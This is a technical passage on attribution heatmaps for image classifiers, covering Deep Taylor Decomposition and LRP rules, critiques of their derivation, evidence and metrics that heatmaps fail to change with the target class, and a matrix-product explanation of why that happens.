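In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues argue that $c_j$ is nearly constant because $a_j$ affects it only indirectly, and two nested sums dilute that effect. If so, one can repeat the step layer by layer down to the pixels.

The 2015 paper also tested a version that doesn't need this assumption. It trains a small extra model to predict each neuron's relevance from the activations below, then decomposes that model's output. On the digits, the versions with and without the assumption gave heatmaps of similar quality. This gives the assumption some support, but the network had only two hidden layers. For two large ImageNet networks, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, Montavon and colleagues used only the version with the assumption, applying the zB rule in the first layer and the z+ rule everywhere else. That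 version needed no tuning, and its heatmaps covered whole objects, including both frogs in a picture of two. LRP-α2β1 worked well on CaffeNet but gave heatmaps that were too sparse on GoogLeNet. However, they also found LRP's heatmaps sharper, with very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image.

### What the assumptions mean for a non-predicted class

DTD requires every bias to be zero or negative. The researchers enforced this condition when training the digit networks, but most networks that people want to explain were trained without it. Suppose a class has 2 points of support, 1 point of opposition and a bias of 3, for a score of 4. Removing all the support leaves a score of 2, so the path never reaches a root. On ImageNet, Montavon and colleagues treated positive biases as extra neurons that can receive relevance. Here the bias would receive 60% of the score, and that part would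 not be assigned to any pixel. With 20 points of support, as a predicted class might have, the same bias would receive only 13%. The bias may therefore take up more of the explanation when the evidence for a class is weaker.

DTD treats the explained output as a ReLU neuron, so the score is never negative and zero means that the object is absent. The digit network learned to use zero this way, but an ordinary classifier doesn't, because zero has no special meaning for scores that go into a softmax. A root of the elephant score is therefore an image where the score is zero, but it may still contain an elephant.

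If the score is zero or negative, DTD has nothing to decompose and the heatmap is empty. Montavon and colleagues intended this, because they required heatmaps to be conservative and free of negative values, and they preferred an empty heatmap to one in which positive and negative relevance cancel out. An empty heatmap is reasonable for a detector that has found nothing, but it can also hide support for a class. Class D in the previous section had 3 points of support and 4 of opposition, and a person who asks what supports class D would like to see the 3. When Gu and colleagues explained random classes, they had to work around the restriction by choosing from the 100 highest-ranked classes so that the score would be positive.

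A score just above zero satisfies the condition, but the z+ explanation then compares the image with a root that has almost the same activations. Class C had a score of 0.1, with 3 points of support and 2.9 of opposition, so reducing the supporting activations by about 3% reaches the root. The explanation divides up only the 0.1 difference in score between the image and the root, and nearly all the evidence for and against the class is present in both.

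The derivation assumes that **relevance behaves like a ReLU activation**, which requires the factor $c$ to barely change when the activations change. In the small network, raising the second activation by 10% changes that neuron's factor by less than 2% for class A. For class C, the same change raises the score from 0.1 to 0.3, and the factor nearly triples, from 0.07 to 0.19. A single activation matters less in a layer with thousands of neurons. But when a score is the small difference between two large sums, a slight change in either sum can still change the score severalfold, and $c$ changes with it. The assumption is therefore least plausible for the marginal classes.

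The factor also has to be positive, which rules out hidden neurons that count as evidence against the class. Using LRP-0 in the last layer preserves such evidence, but it passes negative relevance down to the next layer. The algebra for a single neuron still works with a negative factor, but the heatmap can contain negative values, which DTD's definition of a correct heatmap excludes.

### Objections to the derivation

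Gu and colleagues, who had found nearly identical heatmaps for different classes, looked for the cause in DTD. They proved that adding all the higher-order terms that a first-order expansion omits leads to the same rules, so errors in expanding a single neuron do not cause the similarity. This fits the derivation, in which the neuron is linear between its activations and the root.

Their main objection is to the assumption that relevance equals activation, which they say holds only in the last layer. They are right that it fails in hidden layers, because a hidden neuron has one activation for an image but generally has different relevances for zebra and elephant. But DTD assumes this equality only for networks with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, the 2015 paper already multiplied the activation by further factors, and the 2017 tutorial wrote the assumption as $R_k = a_k c_k$ a year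 before the objection. This version allows a neuron's relevance to differ between classes, so the objection as stated does not refute it. However, this version does depend on $c_k$ being nearly constant.

Sixt and Landgraf dispute that point. They wanted to explain why the heatmaps of many propagation methods do not depend on the parameters of the later layers, a result Sixt, Granz and Landgraf had reported in *When Explanations Lie*. They argue that $c_k$ cannot be constant for all inputs, and that it can be constant locally only if the root points stay in the linear region of the actual input. They also prove that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge this region. A root point for one layer must still lie in a region where all the layers above it are linear, and DTD's search for roots does not enforce this.

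To test it, they built a network with three layers of ten neurons, random weights and no positive biases. They calculated the root points explicitly for 1,000 random inputs and compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the input. If the root and the input lie in the same region, the gradients must be equal. None of the four rules they tried, including the z+ rule, gave equal gradients for all roots. For LRP-γ with γ = 1, the gradients matched for only 38.7% of the root points. In 13.85% of cases, the network had exactly the same output at the root as at the input, so the move to the root could not account for any of the output.

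Equal gradients are necessary but not sufficient for a valid root, so the true share of valid roots could be lower but not higher. The experiment used one tiny, untrained network. That is enough to refute a general guarantee, as Sixt and Landgraf intended, but it doesn't show how often the roots are invalid in a trained image classifier. They expect deeper networks to do worse because those networks have more regions. The z+ rule is still conservative when a root is invalid, because the fractions add up to one regardless, but the result can no longer be justified as a Taylor decomposition of the class score.

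Suppose, then, that all the roots are valid. Sixt and Landgraf show that a different problem appears, and that it depends on whether the root points move when the input changes slightly. If they stay where they are, the whole procedure reduces to

$$R(x) = R(\tilde{x}) + \nabla f_c(x) \odot (x - \tilde{x})$$

where $f_c$ is the score of the target class and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. With a root point at zero that has no relevance, this is gradient times input. The layer-by-layer construction would then have gained nothing over the noisy gradient it was meant to improve on.

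The z+ rule differs from the gradient, and Montavon and colleagues use a small example to show why that can be desirable. A ReLU network with three hidden neurons computes the larger of two inputs. For inputs of 3 and 2, gradient times input gives relevances of 3 and 0. When the second input overtakes the first, all the relevance jumps to the second. The z+ rule gives 2 and 1, and the shares change smoothly as the inputs cross. But the rule also credits the second input with a third of the output, although small changes to that input have no effect on the output. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether one wants a stable picture of what is present or an account of what determined the score.

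Sixt and Landgraf also consider roots that move with the input, as the z+ rule's do, and conclude that the right movement could justify any explanation. Take a neuron that computes $a_1 - a_2$ from activations of 3 and 1. Its output is zero wherever the two inputs share a value $s$, and choosing that point as the root gives relevances of $3 - s$ and $s - 1$. The z+ rule sets $s = 1$, so the relevances are 2 and 0. Continuing to the layer below requires knowing how the first relevance changes with $a_1$. If $s$ stays fixed, the relevance rises by as much as $a_1$ does. If $s$ rises twice as fast as $a_1$, the relevance falls by that amount instead. Both choices give the same relevances at this layer but opposite signs below it, and the theory allows both.

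In practice, people assume that $c$ is constant instead of choosing this movement by hand. In the same example, the z+ rule sets $s$ equal to $a_2$, so the first relevance is $a_1 - a_2$, which still depends on the opposing input. An exact expansion would pass that dependence on to the layer below. DTD instead writes the relevance as $\tfrac{2}{3} a_1$ and holds the $\tfrac{2}{3}$ constant, which removes $a_2$ from every later step.

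DTD does not single out one heatmap. Montavon and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that spreading the score evenly over all pixels, or giving all of it to the first pixel, would satisfy their formal requirements. They relied on the choice of algorithm to exclude such cases. At first they matched the rule to the range of values that a layer's inputs can take, but this still leaves many possible roots. In its 2019 overview of LRP, their group chose rules by practical criteria, including which explanations people find easiest to understand. That is a defensible way to design a tool, but the mathematics then gives no reason to prefer a rule that separates zebra from elephant over one that doesn't.

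Smooth activation functions would not fix the theory either. They remove the linear regions, so a root could lie anywhere, but Sixt and Landgraf show that a network with $n$ layers would then need derivatives of order $n$.

Accurate heatmaps for correct answers cannot settle the dispute. Arras, Osman and Samek reported that LRP-α1β0 located the relevant objects well in a network that answers questions about pictures of simple shapes, and suggested that the independence from later layers might mainly affect very deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf trained a comparable network, which answered 93.47% of questions correctly, and made 1,000 comparisons. The heatmaps changed considerably when they changed the question, which enters the network before its final layers. When they kept the question but explained a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another shape, the heatmap looked the same as the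 one for the correct answer.

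## How the failure shows, and how it is measured

Several years before Sixt and Landgraf's experiment, other researchers had found that heatmaps for ordinary image classifiers could be the same for a right and a wrong answer. Rieger described the effect in a workshop paper, *Separable explanations of neural network decisions* (2017), and in a master's thesis, *Separable explanations of deep neural network decisions* (2018). The DTD heatmap for a lower-scoring class looked identical to the one for the top-scoring class. Rieger called this "diffusion" and concluded that such a heatmap does not meaningfully explain the lower-scoring class.

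### The same heatmap for every class

Gu and colleagues looked for the effect in AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, three standard ImageNet networks. They made four heatmaps of each image, one for each of the three highest-ranked classes and one for ten randomly chosen classes together. They used the zB rule in the first layer and the z+ rule everywhere else. AlexNet's heatmaps were the blurriest, but in all three networks changing the target class made almost no difference. All four heatmaps showed the same foreground object, even the one for the random classes.

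The team judged this by eye, and the classes might really depend on the same pixels, but a further experiment makes that less likely. For a photograph that VGG16 classified as a toyshop, they started LRP from eight neurons in the first dense layer. The eight heatmaps were again almost identical, but the neurons did not all respond to the same things. When the team covered a small patch of the image that mattered to one neuron, such as the face of a toy animal, that neuron's activation often fell more than the others'.

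The effect also appears in small networks and with other methods. Rieger and colleagues found almost no difference between an ordinary network's DTD heatmaps for "trousers" and "dress" on the picture of flared trousers. *MACE* (Kumar, Sehgal and colleagues, 2020) compared several methods, including Grad-CAM, on a photograph of a wolf. The heatmaps for "wolf" and the runner-up, "fox", hardly differed, but this is weaker evidence because wolves and foxes look alike.

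Sixt and colleagues suggest why so few people had noticed the failure. Nobody knows what the correct heatmap is, so it is easy to blame the network for a strange one. Common test datasets, including ImageNet, mostly show one kind of object per image, and a heatmap that highlights that object looks right whichever class it is supposed to explain. The failure may also do little harm in some applications. They give the example of detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features are enough to predict the disease and the image contains little conflicting evidence.

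### Comparing the true class with a random one

Sixt and colleagues also measured the effect. For 200 validation images, they made one heatmap for the true class and one for a random class, and compared the two using structural similarity (SSIM). This measure compares two images $x$ and $y$ within small windows and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2)}$$

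Here $\mu$ is the mean in a window, $\sigma^2$ the variance, $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1, and unrelated noise scores about 0.

Several methods, including DTD and LRP-α1β0, scored very close to 1. The rest scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In one example, the researchers used LRP-α1β0 on VGG-16 to explain "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in the same picture, and scaled both heatmaps to the range from 0 to 1. The L1 norm of the difference, which is based on the absolute difference at each pixel, was 0.000371. Even if this is an average per pixel and not a sum, the heatmaps differed by less than 0.04% of the full range, which is too little for a viewer to see.

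A random ImageNet class usually has little in common with the true one, so shared evidence is a poor explanation for a similarity near 1 between their heatmaps. But the random class may have a negative score, which reverses the signs in its z+ heatmap, and a simple comparison would then rate two heatmaps that differ only in sign as very different. Sixt and colleagues accounted for this in a related test, where they randomised the network's weights, by also comparing each heatmap with the inverted version of the other and keeping the higher similarity.

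They also devised a test that doesn't involve classes, cosine similarity convergence. It places two random relevance vectors on the same upper layer, passes both down through the network, and measures the cosine similarity of the results at each layer. If the results always point in the same direction, the relevance placed on the upper layer can change only the heatmap's scale and sign. With five random vectors for each of the 200 images, every method except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT (a relative of LRP that compares the input with a reference input) reached a similarity of at least 0.99, although LRP-α5β4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. For LRP-α1β0, the median was above 0.999999 even in a network with only six layers. Two random vectors have no evidence in common, so the similarity must come from the backward pass. This is much stronger evidence than the toyshop experiment, which supports the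 same conclusion.

### How far apart are two heatmaps?

A random class is an easy comparison. People more often ask about the runner-up, and Rieger and colleagues built their measure around it. The expected cosine distance (ECD) compares the heatmap $R_A$ for the true class with the heatmap $R_B$ for the class with the second-highest score:

$$\mathrm{ECD} = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\langle R_A, R_B \rangle}{\lVert R_A \rVert_2\, \lVert R_B \rVert_2}\right]$$

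The average covers only test images for which the network finds evidence for at least two classes. The distance is one minus the cosine similarity. For classes A and B in the small network used earlier, it is 0.13 under the z+ rule and 0.55 under LRP-0.

The restriction to images with evidence for two classes matters because explanations that differ only in scale and sign can still have a large cosine distance. For example, the z+ explanations of classes C and D in the same network differed only in this way, and their cosine distance is 2, the largest possible value.

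Noise can also raise the distance. Suppose a method draws the same heatmap for every class but each time adds independent noise as strong as the heatmap itself. The cosine distance between two classes is then about 0.5, almost the same as for LRP-0 in the example, although the method has found nothing specific to either class. This matters in practice because methods that separate classes are often noisy. Sixt and colleagues found that LRP-αβ stopped converging when α and β were large enough, but its heatmaps also became rather noisy. One possible control is to explain the same class twice, the second time on a very slightly altered image. The distance between two classes should be clearly larger than the distance between those two heatmaps.

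Other measures ignore most of the heatmap and compare only the strongest pixels. If $T_k(R)$ is the set of the $k$ pixels with the highest values, the top-k overlap is

$$F = \frac{|T_k(R_A) \cap T_k(R_B)|}{k}$$

In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) used this overlap to test Grad-CAM and four related methods. All five build a heatmap from the activation maps of one layer, usually near the end of the network. They sampled 1,000 validation images for each network, kept those it classified correctly, and compared the top 5% of pixels for the two highest-ranked classes. A method passed if a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test rejected the hypothesis that the median overlap was 50% or more.

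On ImageNet, the five methods passed in 10 of 20 combinations of method and network. All five passed on DenseNet-201 and three on ConvNeXt, but only Score-CAM passed on ResNet-50 and only Grad-CAM++ on VGG-19. Grad-CAM failed on every network except DenseNet-201. The test did not include LRP, so it shows only that class-insensitivity is still common in widely used methods, including some that work differently from LRP.

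The test is easy to pass. Two unrelated heatmaps would share about 5% of their top pixels by chance, yet a method with a median overlap of 45% would pass with a very small p-value if there were enough images. Failing also doesn't always mean the method is at fault. Williamson and colleagues write that heatmaps for an airplane and a barbell should differ more than heatmaps for a terrier and a poodle, but their test uses the same threshold for all pairs, and the two highest-ranked ImageNet classes are often closely related.

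The result also depends on the layer. Four of the five methods failed when the researchers moved from DenseNet's last convolution to the normalisation layer just before the classifier. They attribute the earlier success to sparse, selective activity in the convolution, where fewer than 20 channels were active on average. But that convolution supplies only 32 of the 1,920 channels that DenseNet-201's classifier receives, so the heatmaps that passed may have left out most of the evidence.

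For text, *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI* (2025) proposes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_i P_i \log(P_i/Q_i)$, where $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of word importance for two classes. The formula needs nonnegative values that add up to 1, so one must first convert signed relevances, which may discard the evidence against a class. Swapping the two classes also changes the result.

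### Why separation alone proves little

Cosine distance, structural similarity and top-k overlap compare the two heatmaps only with each other, not with the image or the network. If a method highlighted the elephant in the heatmap for "zebra" and the zebra in the heatmap for "elephant", all three measures would give the same values as for a method that got both animals right.

Random heatmaps do even better. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) tested five methods on three collections of satellite and aerial images, in which each image can have several correct labels, such as farmland and urban land. Their random-class test again used structural similarity, and a baseline that filled every heatmap with random numbers scored 0.96 to 0.98. Their formula gives the similarity itself, for which lower would be better, but they treat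 higher scores as better. Two unrelated noise images also have a similarity near 0. The published scores are therefore almost certainly one minus the similarity, which means the random heatmaps separated the classes best.

On this reading, LRP was the worst at separating the heatmaps for different classes. It scored 0.22 to 0.29, tied with DeepLIFT on one collection and below every other method on the other two. Grad-CAM scored 0.71 to 0.83. Klotz and colleagues used LRP-0 in the last third of the network, LRP-ε in the middle and LRP-γ in the first third, so mixing rules instead of using z+ alone does not guarantee separate heatmaps. Grad-CAM may have done well here, despite its failures in the test by Williamson and colleagues, because farmland and urban land occupy different parts of a scene. The two highest-ranked ImageNet classes often describe the same object, so some of the overlap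 on ImageNet may have been correct.

Some ambiguity remains even when images have several labels. Ships usually appear with sea, so a network may use the water as evidence for both classes. Klotz and colleagues point out that if the target class and the comparison class both depend on a third class in the scene, their heatmaps can be very similar even when the method works correctly.

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications on evaluating explanations and sorts their metrics into 41 groups. One group, output contrastivity, covers comparisons between explanations of different outputs. The review lists it under plausibility, which concerns whether an explanation meets people's expectations, and not under fidelity to the model. That placement is reasonable for a high separation score, as the random heatmaps show. Very low separation can be stronger evidence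 about fidelity. If two classes demonstrably depend on different parts of an image and a method returns the same heatmap for both, the method has misdescribed the network.

### Images in which the right place is known

Testing whether a heatmap is in the right place requires images in which the evidence for each class has a known position. Zhang and colleagues introduced the pointing game, which counts a hit when the highest point of a heatmap lies inside a box around the target object, and a miss otherwise. Accuracy is the fraction of hits. On a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, a method that always points at the zebra gets a hit for the zebra and a miss for the elephant.

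With one object per image, the same method could score 100%. Gu and colleagues found that pointing at the centre of an ImageNet picture was surprisingly accurate. They made the pointing game harder by keeping only the strongest pixels that together held a chosen share of the heatmap's total, and counting a hit only if those pixels all lay inside the box. This penalises relevance on the background, but with a single object it still does not test whether the heatmap changes with the class.

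Researchers can also build images with several objects by putting photographs together in a grid. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, used grids of two by two photographs from four classes, each of which the network had classified with at least 99% confidence on its own. They explained each class in turn and measured the share of positive relevance that fell on its photograph $x_i$:

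$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} R^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} \sum_{p \in x_j} R^+(p)}$$

A perfect heatmap scores 1, while an even spread of relevance scores 0.25. The network's prediction for the whole grid can match at most one of the four classes, so most of these scores are for classes it did not predict. A method that produces the same heatmap for all four classes cannot average more than 0.25, because its four shares add up to 1.

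On this test, one version of LRP located the right photograph better than any other method Rao and colleagues tested, which is surprising after the earlier results. It used LRP-ε in the dense layers, the z+ rule in most convolutional layers and the zB rule in the first. When they replaced the z+ rule with LRP-γ, values of γ up to 0.01 gave poor results at the pixel level, while higher values worked well. Their explanation is that strengthening positive contributions preserves the signs that relevance has in the last layers. The convolutional layers then carry an already good separation down to the pixels.

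It also helped that the dense layers, unlike those in the experiments of Gu and colleagues, did not use the z+ rule, and that the network classified the grid piece by piece and averaged the scores. Its classifier therefore never processed all four photographs at once, whereas an ordinary VGG network connects every neuron of its first dense layer to the whole image. For these reasons, the good result does not contradict the nearly identical heatmaps, and it might not carry over to a normal photograph of two animals.

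A photograph's position in the grid is also an imperfect guide to where the evidence is. Rao and colleagues show a grid with dogs of two breeds in opposite corners. Covering one dog changed the score for the other breed, so the network was using both, and a heatmap that marked only one would have been wrong. To rule this out, they built a version called DiFull, in which each photograph has its own classifier and no connection to the others. They put the same class in two opposite corners and explained the score of only one. Grad-CAM marked both, although one could not have affected the score. LRP's localisation was almost perfect, but there were no connections through which it could send relevance to the wrong photograph, so DiFull does not test how LRP behaves when classes share layers. Rao and colleagues call good localisation on DiFull necessary but not sufficient, because the heatmap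 could still be wrong within a photograph.

Other grids repeat the target class. *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (2021) uses two photographs of the target class and two of other classes, so relevance spread evenly over the grid scores 0.5. Because the target class fills half the grid, the network probably predicts it more often than in a grid of four different classes, which makes this a weaker test of explanations for classes the network did not predict. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) also scores negative relevance, counting it as an error on a target photograph, just as positive relevance is an error on any other. A method that gives no negative relevance, such as the z+ rule for a class with a positive score, can be judged only on where its positive relevance falls.

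Knowing where a class appears is less useful for judging heatmaps of satellite images, because if forest covers the whole scene, any heatmap for "forest" gets a perfect score. Klotz and colleagues tested whether ten metrics gave stable results under small disturbances and different results under large ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two localisation metrics scored lowest, at 0.51 and 0.52, while the random-class test scored 0.60 and the best metric 0.79.

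### Masking the evidence for one class

Masking tests a heatmap against the network's own behaviour, without any boxes or maps. Gu and colleagues found the highest point of the heatmap for the true class, covered it with a 9 × 9 pixel patch, and measured how much that class's score fell. The patch contained the dataset's average pixel values at that position. The average drops on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images were as follows.

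| Patch chosen by | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

LRP did about as well as the plain gradient on VGG16, although LRP's heatmaps hardly changed with the class. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals during the backward pass, did best of these four, and Sixt and colleagues list it among the methods that ignore the later layers. When a picture shows one object, covering the object's most conspicuous part lowers the score for the true class whether or not the method took the class into account.

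The test is informative when it compares two targets. On the photograph of a zebra and an elephant, one would cover the patch where the elephant heatmap peaks, record both scores, and then repeat this with the zebra heatmap. The elephant score should fall more when the elephant patch is covered, and the zebra score when the zebra patch is covered. If the heatmaps are identical, the patches are too, so each score changes by the same amount both times. Gu and colleagues used this crossed design for the eight neurons in the toyshop picture.

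The choice of patch can distort the result. In one aerial image, Klotz and colleagues covered part of the farmland with a black rectangle, and the network's probability for farmland rose from 0.90 to 0.99. The network was not trained on images with black rectangles, so its reaction to one may reveal little about the farmland underneath.

The result also depends on whether one records the score or the probability. Williamson and colleagues covered the top 5% of pixels and measured the fall in the predicted class's probability. On VGG-19, the average fall was 0.154 for LayerCAM, which had failed their overlap test, and 0.132 for their own contrastive method, which had passed it. They suggest that covering features shared by several classes can reduce the network's confidence more than covering the features that distinguish them. The probability of a non-predicted class can even rise instead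 of fall when the patch covers evidence for the predicted class. A test of what supports the elephant class should therefore record the elephant score.

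## Why dense layers blend the evidence for different classes

Researchers have proposed different reasons why the backward pass produces similar heatmaps for different classes, and each explanation implies a different repair. Rieger and colleagues suspect that all classes rely on one large component of the network's activity, which would be a reason to restructure the network. Gu and colleagues attribute the similarity to the neurons that the forward pass switches off, which are the same for every class, and try to cancel the common pattern by comparing classes. Sixt and colleagues attribute it to repeated multiplication by matrices without negative entries, so they would let negative relevance through.

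### A component that all classes share

In the small network used earlier, the first hidden neuron contributed 4 points to each class, and only the two weaker neurons distinguished the classes. Rieger and colleagues hypothesise that trained networks work like this on a large scale, building one salient component for all classes and separating them by small variations on it, rather than building separate features for each class. Ordinary training does not discourage this, because it rewards correct predictions and not explanations that are easy to tell apart.

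The gradient follows the network's function closely enough to pick up the small differences, but with a lot of noise, because a network can be close to the right function everywhere and still have extremely large gradients. Guided backpropagation and DTD reduce the noise by dropping negative signals. This makes them follow the network's connections more than the function it computes, and the shared component is the strongest signal along those connections. How fast the classes mix depends on how densely the layers are connected, so Rieger and colleagues looked for the problem in the dense layers. They expected the same problem in recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and might predict the class from small variations in one large internal state.

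They tested the hypothesis only indirectly, by restructuring networks and comparing the heatmaps, and did not measure the shared component itself. If they are right, nearly equal heatmaps could fairly represent what supports each class, but they would not explain why the network predicted one class over the others.

### What the forward pass switches off

Gu and colleagues start from the ReLU masks and pooling switches that the backward pass inherits from the forward pass. The masks record which neurons are active, and the switches record which neuron in each neighbourhood had the largest activation. Relevance reaches only the neurons that the masks and switches select, so only certain pixels can receive it, and these pixels are the same for zebra and elephant. Gu and colleagues conclude that an LRP heatmap shows the pattern of these pixels, with only slightly different values for different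 classes. They cite earlier findings that nearly all the information about an image lies in which neurons are active, not in their precise activations.

Masks and switches limit where relevance can go, but they don't determine how much goes there. In the small network, all three hidden neurons were active, so the masks were the same for both classes. The similarity of the two explanations still ranged from 0.31 to 0.87, depending on the rule. We still need to explain why the values for the two classes differ so little under the z+ rule.

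Sixt and colleagues reject masks and switches as the cause, because LRP-0 uses the same masks and switches as the z+ rule but does not turn random relevance vectors into the same heatmap. The plain gradient does not do this either, although Gu and colleagues had extended their explanation to it.

### Products of non-negative matrices

The explanation that Sixt and colleagues give instead treats each layer's rule as a matrix. Under the z+ rule, relevance moves down one layer by

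$$R^{(l-1)} = Z_l\, R^{(l)}, \qquad (Z_l)_{jk} = \frac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}^+}$$

Column $k$ of $Z_l$ lists the fractions of neuron $k$'s relevance that go to each neuron below. For a network with $n$ layers, the heatmap is the starting relevance multiplied by all the matrices:

$$R^{(0)} = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, R^{(n)}$$

None of these matrices has a negative entry. Sixt and colleagues prove that the product of an infinite sequence of such matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix $u\gamma^\top$, a column vector times a row vector. Multiplying it by any starting relevance $v$ gives $(\gamma^\top v)\,u$, so $v$ affects only the factor multiplying the fixed vector $u$.

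For the z+ rule the result is even simpler. Because the rule conserves relevance, every column of the product adds up to 1, so in the limit all the columns are identical. The heatmap for class $c$ is then

$$R^{(0)} = S_c\, u$$

The class score is all that remains of the class.

In the proof, the columns of the first matrix can be pictured as arrows with no negative coordinates that span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix mixes these arrows with non-negative weights, so the new arrows lie inside the old cone. Sixt and colleagues track the cosine of the largest angle between any two arrows. This cosine never falls and cannot exceed 1, so it converges. They show that it can converge to a value below 1 only in special cases, which the theorem excludes.

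These cases define the theorem's conditions. The matrices must have a limited size, and their entries must approach fixed values along the sequence. In the limit, no column may be zero and no two columns may be orthogonal. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal if no row is non-zero in both, which means that the two neurons pass relevance to no neuron in common. The theorem would therefore not apply to a network with a separate block of neurons for each class.

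The theorem does not establish how quickly the columns converge, which matters because a real network has a limited number of layers. To estimate the speed, Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with the shapes of VGG-16's layers. When half the entries were zero and the rest positive, the columns became identical to within floating-point precision after seven multiplications. Because these matrices were random, the collapse does not require a shared component created by training.

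Two neurons per layer are enough to see the effect. Let each neuron pass 70% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 30% to the other. Class A starts with all its relevance on the first neuron and class B with all of it on the second. The table also includes a second matrix, which has negative entries but conserves relevance too:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad N = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

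| Layers passed | Class A under $M$ | Similarity of A and B | Class A under $N$ | Similarity of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.72 | (1.5, −0.5) | −0.60 |
| 2 | (0.58, 0.42) | 0.95 | (2.5, −1.5) | −0.88 |
| 3 | (0.532, 0.468) | 0.99 | (4.5, −3.5) | −0.97 |

Class B always has the same two numbers in reverse order. Under $M$, the angle between the two classes shrinks from 90 degrees to 44, 18 and 7 degrees after one, two and three layers. Each layer multiplies the difference between the two neurons by 0.4 because the columns of $M$ overlap. Both neurons send at least 0.3 of their relevance to each neuron below, so 60% goes to the same places and only 40% can differ. In larger conserving matrices without negative entries, the pair of columns with the least overlap determines the slowest rate at which the difference between classes can shrink.

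### Why negative entries bring noise

The matrix $N$ keeps the classes apart, but each layer doubles the difference between the two neurons. After three layers, their relevances are 4.5 and −3.5, which still sum to 1. The doubling applies to every difference, including those unrelated to the classes. Suppose a slight change to the image moves 0.01 of the starting relevance from one neuron to the other. Each neuron's relevance then changes by 0.08 after three layers and by about 10 after ten layers, which is ten times the total. Under $M$, the same change would shrink to 0.0006 after three layers, but the averaging that removes such accidental differences also removes the differences between classes.

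The similarity under $N$ also approaches −1, so the two explanations become nearly the same pattern with opposite signs. They would look alike again if plotted without the signs.

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, use the same kind of matrix to calculate how large relevances can become under LRP-αβ. If the starting relevance is not negative and adds up to 1, then $t$ layers below the output

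$$\sum R^+ \le 2^{t-1}\alpha^t, \qquad \sum R^- \ge -2^{t-1}\beta\,\alpha^{t-1}$$

where the first sum covers the positive relevances and the second the negative ones. For LRP-α2β1, the limits after three layers are 32 and −16. These are worst cases, and typical values may be far smaller. With β = 0, the z+ rule, the relevances stay between 0 and 1 at any depth. The supplement to *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* reports what happens in practice. On ResNet-50 and two newer networks, removing the pixels that LRP ranked highest affected the prediction less when β was too high or γ too low.

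Even with many negative entries, a layer with thousands of neurons can shrink the differences between classes if the part that all columns share is large enough. This would explain why LRP-α2β1, which does pass on negative relevance, converged in the experiments by Sixt and colleagues.

Sixt and colleagues' cleanest evidence for the role of signs comes from DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When they removed only this mixing, DeepLIFT's relevance vectors also aligned, apart from numerical failures in the lowest layers of ResNet-50. The network's ReLU masks were the same in both versions, so they cannot have caused the difference.

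### Dense layers, convolutions and ResNet-50

Cosine similarity convergence, the test with two random relevance vectors, measures how close a trained network comes to the rank-1 limit. The ratio of the matrix product's largest singular value to its second largest would be a more direct measure, since it grows without limit as the matrix approaches rank 1. But the full product is very large, and computing its singular values takes a lot of computation.

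Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network with four convolutional and two dense layers, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images. Nearly all the methods reached the 0.99 mentioned earlier, and on ResNet-50 even LRP-α5β4 converged considerably. PatternAttribution, a method that estimates which part of a neuron's input is signal and which is noise, converged more slowly than the z+ rule but still exponentially.

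In convolutional layers, the measure compares the two vectors separately at each position of the grid. A similarity of 0.99 therefore means that the channels at a position always share relevance in nearly the same proportions, but the total relevance at that position can still vary. A method could converge almost perfectly by this measure and still give more relevance to the left half of the image for zebra and to the right half for elephant.

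Whether the z+ rule can keep the evidence for different classes separate depends on the type of layer. Two neurons in a dense layer share all their inputs. If the weights were random, both neurons would have positive weights for about a quarter of these inputs, so their columns would almost certainly overlap. The first dense layer of VGG-16 also takes input from every position in the grid. Applying the z+ rule to the dense layers therefore removes even the coarse difference between left and right, and the convolutional layers cannot restore it.

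A 1 × 1 convolution never moves relevance from one position to another, so the classes blend only within each position. Its columns for different positions are orthogonal, which is one of the cases the theorem excludes. Larger kernels overlap only with their neighbours, so blending across the whole image takes more layers.

Sixt and colleagues checked this with a mixed scheme that uses LRP-0 in the dense layers and LRP-αβ in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, the relevance vectors did not converge in the dense layers but began to converge as soon as they reached the convolutional layers. The dense layers could still strengthen or weaken whole regions of the heatmap but could not change which details stood out within a region. This coarse control may be enough to separate the evidence for a zebra and an elephant in the same photograph. It would help much less with two dog breeds when the evidence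 for both lies in details of the same face.

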